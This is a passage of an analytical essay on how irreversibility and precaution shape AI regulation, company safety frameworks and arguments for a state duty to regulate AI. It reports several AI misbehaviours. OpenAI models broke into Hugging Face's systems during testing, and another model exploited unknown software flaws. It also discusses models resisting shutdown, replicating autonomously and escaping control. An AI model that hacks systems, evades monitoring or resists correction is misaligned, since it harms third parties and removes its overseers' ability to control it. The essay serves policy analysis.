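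Under HUDERIA, the impact assessment method that the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted in November 2024, an assessor judges the severity of an impact by its scale, scope and reversibility, and also considers its probability. The severity criteria are close to those in the UN's guiding principles on business, but with "reversibility" in place of "irremediable character". The change of wording may matter. If a person is wrongly refused a disability pension, paying her the money later with interest may remedy the loss, but it cannot reverse the year she spent in poverty.

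States and companies do not have to use HUDERIA. A state could comply with the convention using another method if that method properly accounted for severity, which it could hardly do without considering whether the harm would last.

### Leaving the final decision to a person

The member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" to decisions whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse" or which may involve life and death.

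Irreversibility alone can meet this test, without any finding that the harm would be serious. AI can still be used when the test is met. For example, a hospital could use a system that recommends amputating a patient's foot, as long as a surgeon made the final decision.

Human control protects people only if the person in charge can recognise a bad recommendation. A surgeon who examines the patient can probably do this, but an official who approves 300 deportation orders a day on a program's advice probably cannot, and the deportations will be as hard to reverse as if the program had ordered them itself. Whether the rule applies also depends on how one describes a decision. Deleting one old photograph is irreversible, but few people would want a human to approve every deletion by an automatic filing system.

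The UNESCO recommendation invokes the precautionary principle separately, in its section on the environment. Under that section, governments should favour precaution if nobody can show that an AI application will have its intended effect or that its safeguards justify using it. The damage does not have to be irreversible. Neither rule is legally binding, because a UNESCO recommendation is soft law, like the Rio Declaration.

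### Speculative evidence in Brazil's bill

Bill 2338/2023, which Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in Brazil's Senate in May 2023, refers to irreversibility twice. One reference is in the criteria for updating the list of high-risk systems, which require the responsible authority to consider whether the harmful results could be irreversible or difficult to reverse. This resembles Article 7(2) of the AI Act, but Pacheco's text did not include the Act's rule classifying most harms in advance as hard to reverse. A Brazilian regulator could therefore use the criterion to distinguish between systems by how reversible their harms are.

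The other provision covers the impact assessments required for high-risk systems. If a system may have irreversible or hard-to-reverse impacts, the provision cites the precautionary principle and requires the assessment to also consider evidence that is incipient, incomplete or speculative.

Principle 15 also connects irreversible damage with uncertain evidence, but courts applying precaution have excluded speculation, as Preston did in *Telstra* and the EU courts did in *Pfizer*. The Brazilian provision conflicts with these rulings less than it seems to, because it concerns what an assessor has to read and discuss, whereas the courts were deciding what could justify a restriction or shift the burden of proof. A company could consider a speculative danger, explain why it thinks the danger is remote, and release the system.

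That is a reasonable use for irreversibility. Writing a few pages about an unlikely danger takes little effort, and if the harm is permanent, there may be no later chance to learn from a mistake. But there is always another danger to speculate about, so a cautious company might fill a report with unlikely disasters and make the probable ones hard to find. The provision would work better with some limit, such as excluding dangers for which nobody can describe a mechanism.

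The Senate passed an amended version of the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill imposes no duties unless it becomes law, and deputies can change its wording.

### California's numbers

California avoids the word altogether. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of conduct:

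- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

With a numerical threshold, nobody has to argue about what "irreversible" means, choose a time limit for recovery, or decide whether a substitute is good enough. A court can count the injured after an incident, but a developer has to estimate the number beforehand, and experts may disagree widely about how many people a cyberattack on a water company would hurt.

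The definition also gives permanent and temporary losses the same weight. A cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment counts as catastrophic even if insurers cover the full loss within a year. If a model helped someone wipe out an obscure beetle species, the loss would not count unless the beetle was worth a billion dollars as property. Harm spread over many incidents can also fall outside the definition, because the law counts each incident separately. If criminals used copies of a model with published weights in 500 separate attacks, each injuring two people, a thousand people would be injured but no single attack would reach the threshold.

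California's reporting deadlines differ from the EU's in the same way. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, but they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The deadline depends on whether someone can still prevent the injury, which seems a better reason for haste than the permanence of a disruption that has already happened.

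Besides giving irreversibility different roles, these texts apply the word to different things:

| Text | What must be hard to reverse | Effect | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 7(2) | A system's outcome | Counts towards listing a use as high-risk | Binding from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 3(49) | A disruption of critical infrastructure, which must also be serious | Makes the disruption reportable within two days | Binding |
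| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.2.2 | Changes that follow if a risk materialises | Helps decide whether the risk is systemic | Voluntary |
| Digital Services Act, recital 79 | A platform's impact | Can make the impact more significant | Guides interpretation |
| HUDERIA | An impact on rights, democracy or the rule of law | Adds to severity | Voluntary |
| UNESCO recommendation | A decision's impact | A person makes the final decision | Soft law |
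| Brazil's bill, as introduced | Harmful results and impacts | Counts towards listing; widens the evidence to consider | None yet |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | None | Binding |

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no known enforcement decision or court judgment has depended on any of these words. This is unsurprising for Article 7, which does not apply yet. Much of the rest is voluntary or addressed to companies that assess themselves, so disputes over its meaning may never reach a court.

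*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission had requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents involving their most advanced models. The questions covered the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. None of these questions depends on whether the damage was reversible. One incident the newsletter mentions, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, whether or not Hugging Face could repair the damage.

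Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for full enforcement. They objected that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those claims. The same objection applies to irreversibility, because under the Code the company that wants to sell a model is the first to judge whether the model's possible harm would take "extraordinary" effort to repair.

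### Deployments that are difficult to reverse

On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, published a joint statement on AI. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the Commission called the joint statement an unusual step on its news page. The advisers argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They want the EU to keep its existing rules strong and build its capacity to evaluate models independently of the companies that make them.

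The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends that lower-risk applications be allowed to progress faster, but that "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" have more rigorous testing, human supervision and effective safeguards. Because of the "or", a deployment that is hard to reverse needs this extra care even if it is neither high-risk nor highly autonomous. This goes further than the AI Act, under which irreversibility alone never makes a system high-risk.

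The advisers also apply the idea to the deployment itself, which can be easy to reverse even when the harm is not. A company can switch off a medical chatbot, but it can't bring back a patient who died after following the chatbot's advice. Conversely, a tax office may find it nearly impossible to stop using an AI system once it has dismissed the staff who did the work before, even if the system has not yet harmed anyone. The advisers stress that people, organisations and societies are becoming more dependent on AI, which suggests they had cases like the tax office in mind.

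This is close to the economic idea of irreversibility, in which it can be worth giving something up now to keep options open. It also gives regulators something they can check before any harm occurs. For example, an official can ask the tax office whether it has kept enough trained staff to work without the system for a month.

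## Irreversibility in AI companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI and Meta have used irreversibility to decide which dangers to test their models for. They explain these choices in their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities each company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists twelve developers that have published one.

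Most frameworks concentrate on a few extreme dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that one reason for this focus is that the impacts could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered".

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document that the company first issued in December 2023. Under this version, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

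- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** without advanced AI, nobody could cause the harm on the same scale or at the same cost, using tools such as those available in 2021.
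- **"Instantaneous or irremediable":** once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a "Tracked Category". The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release against two thresholds in each category. Before release, a model that reaches the "High" threshold generally needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

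A capability that doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria may become a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies without setting High and Critical thresholds. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are in this group. OpenAI can also address a risk outside the framework, as it now does with persuasion.

### How the criteria fit together

To meet all five criteria, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The table applies the last criterion to four hypothetical harms, assuming that each meets the other four criteria.

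| Invented harm | Immediate? | Feasible remedy? | Last criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve gas kills 3,000 people | Yes | No | Met |
| Cyberattack stops payments for a week and costs $300 billion; banks then restore service | Yes | Yes | Met |
| Engineered fungus slowly destroys wheat harvests and nobody can stop it | No | No | Met |
| Chatbot's bad medical advice kills 500 people a year for ten years | No | Yes, correct the chatbot | Not met |

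The last harm kills more people than the gas attack, and every death is permanent, but it still seems to fail OpenAI's criterion because the later deaths were not inevitable once the first ones had happened. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* paraphrases the criterion as "immediate or irreversible", but the deaths caused by the chatbot would qualify under that wording. OpenAI's definition of "irremediable" concerns whether anyone can still prevent the harm, while the term in the UN's guiding principles on business concerns restoring the victims.

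This helps explain why the criterion pairs two such different properties. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes the criteria as a way to find the risks the company should prepare for in advance. If a harm is immediate, there is no time to respond, and if it is irremediable, no response will work. A company can deal with a slow, remediable harm after it appears if somebody notices it, but five hundred extra deaths a year could go unnoticed for a long time among other deaths from illness.

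Unlike Principle 15, OpenAI's test requires severity in every case, so the extinction of an obscure beetle species would not qualify even though it is irreversible. Severity alone is not enough, as the chatbot example shows.

### What the criteria left out

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. It wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need society-wide solutions, but it did not say which criterion they failed. It may have been the last criterion, because opinions usually change gradually and people can answer propaganda. However, a campaign that deceives voters two days before an election takes effect quickly, and a country may have no feasible way to rerun the election.

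Autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources, is a harder case for the criteria. Harm from an escaped model with this ability could be very difficult to remedy, but OpenAI made the ability a Research Category because its accounts of how the harm would happen were not yet mature enough. By contrast, OpenAI began tracking self-improvement partly because the risk was "potentially irremediable".

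Unlike Principle 15, OpenAI's framework treats immature evidence as a reason to give a possibly irremediable danger less protection. OpenAI could fairly reply that it cannot apply a test nobody has designed, and that research is itself a precaution, like the wildlife surveys the court ordered at Brown Mountain. But those surveys had to come before the logging, whereas a Research Category does not by itself oblige OpenAI to delay a model until the research is done.

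### Meta's version

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one source of its criteria. The framework (Meta, 2025) covers only risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It has no separate criterion of measurability, but to count as plausible, a risk must include at least one scenario that testers can simulate.

Meta defines "catastrophic" as having "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects", without giving a number of deaths or dollars. Irreversibility therefore comes into the test twice. Read strictly, the definition requires even an immediate harm to be potentially irreversible, which makes the word "instantaneous" much less useful. The cyberattack on payments might then meet OpenAI's test and fail Meta's. This is arguable, though, because Meta requires only potential irreversibility, and the attack might have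 had permanent effects if the banks had been slower.

Based on these criteria, Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios if the company could not reduce the risk.

When choosing which risks to cover, both companies consider whether the harm would be irremediable, but not whether a model's release would be permanent. This matters especially for Meta, which planned to keep publishing model weights that it could never recall. Meta does consider the planned type of release when choosing tests, and OpenAI counts publishing weights as a change that can require a new assessment.

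Meta has since replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the two earlier areas. The threshold now depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. That is easier to meet than "uniquely enable", because a model can contribute a great deal to an attack that was possible without it. But the scope section no longer includes the promise to "stop development" and refers only to a table of measures. According to the introduction, Meta would develop or deploy such a model when it has put safeguards in place and validated them.

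### Frameworks based on severity and legal categories

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's SB 53 and the EU code for general-purpose models. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It does not list irremediability as a criterion, and OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

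The new document also has a much lower severity threshold. Its definition of systemic risk closely follows SB 53's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count, but would be far below the threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

Leaving out irremediability makes little difference for loss of control, since a model that nobody can shut down is almost by definition hard to remedy. It makes more difference for manipulation, which OpenAI had excluded under its own criteria a year earlier. Even so, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The document describes three tiers of capability for each of the other dangers but none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring how people use a model after release. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside the new document, and OpenAI (2026) calls it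 "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind reached a different result on manipulation, and its stated reasons don't rely on any legal category. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The change may happen "over the course of interactions with the model", so the harm can build up slowly, but it must still reach a severe scale. They also extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down.

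The announcement describes a framework that deals with risks "in proportion to their severity" and does not mention reversibility. In April 2026 the company added a set of lower thresholds to find less extreme risks sooner. A developer that sorts risks by severity has no reason to exclude the chatbot's ten years of bad advice, but it has no special reason to prioritize a permanent loss over a temporary one of the same size.

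### When a company cannot rule out a danger

Companies also take precautions when their tests are inconclusive. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic likewise applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

The practice makes sense because some tests can rule out a danger but not confirm one. A model that fails simple hacking exercises almost certainly cannot break into a well-defended bank, but one that solves them all might still fail at the bank. Finding out could take experts weeks, and the company has to decide how to treat the model in the meantime. OpenAI also regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

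This precaution concerns evidence and is separate from irreversibility. A company could apply it to harms that people can repair in a week, or it could track only permanent harms and still demand firm proof before treating any model as dangerous. Principle 15 combines the two, since its rule on uncertainty applies only to certain kinds of damage. OpenAI's practice follows a similar order. Its five criteria select the dangers that have thresholds, and doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold then counts against the model. Dangers that the criteria exclude have no thresholds, so this precaution doesn't apply to them.

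OpenAI used the practice on its Astra model in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. In one evaluation, the model had found and used two previously unknown software flaws. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before acting, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls.

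The practice works only if somebody suspects the danger. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. One remedy is to assume from the start that a model is dangerous. Eight months earlier, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) had reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, but evidently that did not ensure enough monitoring during development.

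### Companies that write their own triggers

One criticism of these frameworks is that companies choose the criteria, apply them to their own models and can change them when they become inconvenient. Under Meta's 2025 procedure, if a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and check whether other barriers to the catastrophe remained. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. This is reasonable if the barriers are real, but it lets a company change its criteria after a model has met them.

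OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them.

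Other critics find the commitments too vague or the thresholds too high. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Meta's commitment "very high-level" and said its threshold for cyberattacks seemed very high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another forum post, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. As of early December, no replacement for version 2 is known.

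Revisions can strengthen a framework as well as weaken it. The changes OpenAI announced in August were mostly stricter. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It also made monitoring compulsory for more of its training. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. By contrast, OpenAI narrowed the framework in 2025 by removing persuasion.

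The companies mainly defend a high bar by arguing that it directs effort to the worst risks. OpenAI set its bar so that these risks would receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it deals with many lesser harms through other policies. Meta similarly wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". Because testing is expensive and a company has a limited number of experts, this is a good argument for requiring harm to be severe, but a weaker one for requiring it to be instantaneous or irremediable, since neither property measures magnitude.

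A company that has signed the EU code has less freedom over which risks to cover. The code requires signatories such as OpenAI to assess the risk of manipulation, so OpenAI would depart from the code if it dropped that risk on the ground that the harm is slow or remediable. OpenAI can rewrite its Frontier Governance Framework, but it has committed to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

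## The argument that precaution obliges governments to regulate AI

The EU and California chose to regulate advanced AI, and other governments have chosen not to. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the danger of human extinction. They leave open what the regulation should contain. They aim to establish that the duty exists, which would give campaigners a claim to bring before human rights courts and committees.

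### The argument in six premises

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
2. It applies beyond the environment, including to dangerous technologies.
3. AI might cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.
4. Experts disagree about whether this could happen, and precaution is meant for this kind of scientific uncertainty.
5. In such a case the principle requires states to act and does not merely permit them to.
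6. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave but uncertain threats, including threats that private companies create.

The argument can work without some of these premises. The right to life binds states whatever the legal status of precaution, so a court could use precaution merely as a guide to what that right requires. But every version of the argument depends on extinction through AI being plausible enough to count as a threat.

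### Whether precaution binds states

Druzin and colleagues call precaution a general principle of international law, but much of their evidence concerns treaties and custom. They list treaties that include precaution, on the ozone layer, fish stocks, chemicals and biodiversity. These treaties help to show that a custom has formed only if states also act with caution outside them, and do so because they believe the law requires it.

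The best judicial support comes from ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor companies to explore the international seabed for minerals. The judges observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments included precaution, and that this had "initiated a trend" towards making it customary law, but they did not say that it had already become so. They described Principle 15 as a "non-binding statement", which became an obligation for the sponsoring states only because the seabed mining regulations incorporated it.

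The World Trade Organization had been more reluctant to recognize precaution as law in 1998, in a dispute over the European ban on meat from animals treated with growth hormones. The European Communities argued that precaution was a customary rule, or at least a general principle of law. The United States replied that it was an "approach" and not customary law. Canada called it an "emerging principle" that might become a general principle of law in future. The WTO Appellate Body found it "less than clear" that WTO members had accepted precaution as general or customary law, and thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to decide the question. But it ruled that precaution could not override the WTO treaty requirement to base such bans on a risk assessment.

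The International Court of Justice did not settle the matter in its 2025 climate opinion either. According to the text published by the United Nations, the guiding principles of the climate treaties, including precaution, "do not constitute standalone obligations" within those treaties. A government can therefore reject the first premise on respectable legal grounds. It would find it harder to deny that precaution affects how courts interpret duties it has already accepted.

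### From the environment to AI

Principle 15 is about preventing "environmental degradation", so Druzin and colleagues need another basis for applying precaution to AI, such as public health. States have applied precaution to chemicals, food and biotechnology, and in 2002 an EU court held that the precautionary principle protects health and consumer safety "in all the Community's spheres of activity". That ruling is strong authority within the EU, but it doesn't bind the United States or China.

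Supporters of a duty to regulate AI also argue from the purpose of environmental law. The Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 connects the environment with the right to life. If states adopted precaution to keep people alive, it would be strange for the principle to cover a pesticide that might kill thousands but not an AI system that might kill everyone. This is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but weaker evidence that they have done so, because governments often regulate one danger and neglect a similar one.

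Not all the authorities they cite support extending the principle to AI. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, whom they cite for the view that states *must* act on reasonable grounds for concern, also thinks that in general international law the principle is "restricted to the environment". In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body likewise remarked that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". Its use in health law has grown since then, but applying it to AI would extend it further.

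### Whether extinction is more than a hypothetical risk

Extinction is irreversible on any definition of the word. The difficulty lies in showing that there is a threat.

Druzin and colleagues describe two failures that would be worst in combination. Developers might lose control of a system more intelligent than they are, and they might have failed to give it goals that match what people want. If both happened, people would face a harmful system they could not stop. If only the goals were wrong, people could still correct the system, and if only control were lost, the system might still behave well.

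The paper also follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in explaining why a system might resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, keeps its goal and acquires resources. So even a system designed to make paper clips, with no malice towards people, would have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

That is a hypothesis with a mechanism, which courts take more seriously than bare suspicion. But the authors then rely on the number of worried experts and conclude that "the level of alarm meets the threshold" of serious or irreversible damage. They cite a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, in which over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In *Telstra*, Preston gave little weight to fears that had no reasonable basis in evidence. AI researchers know far more about AI than the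 residents of Cheltenham knew about radiation, but a judge would still want to know why the researchers answered as they did. The survey question was also not about extinction, since a nuclear war could leave many survivors.

The argument can survive disagreement among experts. Preston accepted that a rigorous hypothesis could qualify even if only a minority of experts supported it. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges let governments rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". But disagreement does not establish a threat, since experts can disagree about pure speculation.

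An EU court would ask for scientific data on a specific risk. Such data would have been hard to provide for the models that a vetoed 2024 California bill was meant to cover, which the bill's legislative analysis described as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A lawyer could have called the danger hypothetical with some justification, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

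Events since then have made part of the case easier to prove. The break-in at Hugging Face and the software flaws that OpenAI's Astra found and used show, from observation of real systems, that a model can cause harm outside its test environment before its developer understands its abilities. An EU court would be unlikely to dismiss this particular risk as conjecture.

They do not show that AI could cause extinction. A system would have to escape permanently, defeat every attempt to stop it and obtain the means to kill everyone. In the neonicotinoid litigation, judges accepted a gap in the evidence about how much harm was too much, but not weak evidence about one of the routes to the harm. They might treat the steps to extinction in the same way. There is now evidence for the early steps, but the later ones are still extrapolation. A court would therefore find it easier to uphold compulsory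 containment and testing than a ban on all advanced models justified only by the risk of extinction.

EU judges give authorities wide discretion, which helps a government defend its restrictions but also helps a government that has studied the evidence and decided not to regulate. For the argument to succeed, a court would have to require regulation, which goes much further than upholding it.

If an Australian statute instead applied the *Telstra* test to AI, the condition of considerable uncertainty would be easy to meet, so the case would depend on whether the threat was plausible. If it was, Preston's rule would require decision-makers to assume the damage, and no benefit could outweigh an assumed extinction. Developers would have to prove that the risk was negligible, but no accepted method exists for proving this about a system more capable than any yet built. Judges would probably avoid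 this result by demanding more evidence of the threat at the start, or by comparing the risks of the options, as Peel recommends.

Druzin and colleagues favour a similar shift in the burden of proof. Developers hold most of the information about their models, so it seems fair to make them produce it. But Druzin and colleagues also want governments to keep AI products off the market until people "fully" understand their potential adverse effects. No developer fully understands its models, so this would amount to a ban. They concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support, and cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

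### Requiring action or removing an excuse

Supporters of this argument call the language of Principle 15 mandatory. It is, but it only forbids governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A minister who rejects a licensing requirement for AI developers because she thinks a cheaper testing rule would protect people equally well is not relying on scientific uncertainty, even if she is wrong about the costs.

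The principle bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. To argue that it also imposes a duty to regulate, Druzin and colleagues cite the judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, who thought it could "potentially" be read as an obligation to act. They also describe a weaker reading, in which precaution justifies regulation but doesn't require it. Even this reading would help a government defend a restriction on an AI product against a trade complaint.

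Due diligence gives them a stronger argument. In 2011 ITLOS held that precaution is "an integral part" of a sponsoring state's duty of due diligence, even where the mining regulations do not apply. The same opinion introduced the rule against disregarding "plausible indications" of risk, which the International Court of Justice later adopted. ITLOS added that riskier activities call for stricter diligence, and that measures sufficient today may become insufficient as scientists learn more. On this reasoning, a government would find it harder to defend ignoring the Hugging Face break-in than ignoring a thought experiment about AI ten years earlier.

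Applying this to AI raises two difficulties. First, the 2011 duty belonged to states that had agreed to sponsor mining companies under the UN's law of the sea treaty, and no treaty gives states an equivalent responsibility for all their AI developers. Second, a state can take a risk seriously without restricting the activity. When Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea in 2001, the tribunal did not stop the plant from operating, but decided that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to share information about the risks and work out ways to deal with them.

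EU law offers a stronger precedent. *Pillbox 38* (2016) concerned rules on electronic cigarettes, then a fairly new product. The Court of Justice held that the legislature had to act once it knew of "serious scientific information" about potential risks to health. As Druzin and colleagues argue, this makes precaution a reason authorities must act, not just a defence of what they have done. But the case was a company's challenge to rules the legislature had already made, so the court did not have to decide what it would have ordered if the legislature had done nothing.

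### What the right to life adds

The right to life is the most promising part of the argument. It already binds states through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and regional treaties, and Druzin and colleagues also consider it customary law. Human rights law does not bind AI companies directly, but it requires states to protect people from private companies, from the states' own officials, and from dangers that no human controls, such as disease.

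How certain the danger must be depends on the type of case. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned police failure to protect a family from a known individual, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk". The risk of extinction through AI would probably fail that test. The court has required less certainty for dangerous activities such as operating waste sites and reservoirs. States must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of these activities before anyone dies.

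The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, goes further in its General Comment 36. It says states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and can violate the right even if nobody is killed. The committee also endorses a precautionary approach to environmental damage and climate change. Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, argued that intervening at the last minute is too late.

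These authorities support a duty to deal with dangers early, but they would have to be read broadly to cover extinction through AI. Engineers understand how waste sites explode and reservoirs flood, whereas the threat from an AI system that nobody has built is much less "foreseeable" in this sense. The argument also relies on *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered the danger that rising seas would pose to Torres Strait Islanders in ten to fifteen years. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period gave Australia time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it has time to protect people from AI, provided it was in fact using that time.

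*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) goes further, stating that under international law and the laws of most states, people have a right to government protection from catastrophic AI harm. As evidence that human rights law is legitimate, it notes that every UN member has ratified at least one of the nine core human rights treaties, and about 80 per cent have ratified four or more. Those figures show that states broadly accept the treaties, but not that states agree the treaties cover an AI catastrophe.

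In its most defensible form, the duty therefore requires a state where companies build the most capable models to find out what dangers those models pose and to supervise the companies well enough to respond. This is narrower than a duty to regulate AI to prevent extinction. Human rights bodies give states considerable freedom to choose how they comply. The EU could argue that it already does, because its Code of Practice makes signatories assess the risk of losing control over a model. Druzin and colleagues complained that existing rules did not address extinction, but they wrote before the code appeared. Their argument is now strongest against a government that has plausible warnings and makes no serious attempt to investigate them.

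### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection applies to any argument from precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he writes that the principle threatens to be "paralyzing, forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". Suppose a government delays a new model by two years because it might help someone make a biological weapon. If researchers would have used the model to develop a cure for a fatal disease, patients may die because of the delay. Their deaths would also be serious and irreversible, so a rule against risking such harm forbids both the release and the delay.

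Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, concludes that the precautionary principle is "probably not" much help with AI. The project doubts that scientists know enough about AI's dangers to justify using the principle. Even if they do, the principle does not show whether it would be worse to suffer the harms of AI or to give up benefits such as faster vaccine development. The project also repeats Sunstein's suspicion that precaution appeals to people because losses upset them more than equal gains please them. That may explain the principle's appeal to some people, but it does not show that a particular danger is imaginary. The project also points out an opposite bias in people who give more weight to immediate profits than to distant harms.

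The paralysis objection is strongest against a rule that treats every possible harm as a reason to prohibit. It is much weaker against the text of Principle 15, which prohibits no activity and lets a government compare the costs of its options. However, Druzin and colleagues need a stronger principle than that text provides. The closer they come to saying that a possible extinction *requires* restrictions, the more they need to explain why the dangers of restriction do not count equally.

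Supporters of this argument draw on Sunstein's own "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which applies when people face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign it a probability. He thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" in these cases, and that regulators should look for the least costly way to obtain it. The principle avoids paralyzing regulators because it does not treat all harms alike. If regulation delayed medical research by two years, the loss would be terrible for the people who needed it, but humanity could recover. Critics of AI regulation who cite *Laws of Fear* often omit this principle.

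The precautionary principle is less helpful when both regulating and not regulating could lead to catastrophe. AI development has been compared to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country keeps going because it cannot trust the others to stop. If a careful country slows down alone and a reckless one takes the lead, the restriction could make disaster more likely. A government therefore has a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals before adopting the most severe measures, though this does not justify neglecting testing in the meantime. The principle also needs to require some minimum of evidence. Otherwise, anyone could demand a large margin of safety by inventing a sufficiently terrible story.

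### Lost benefits

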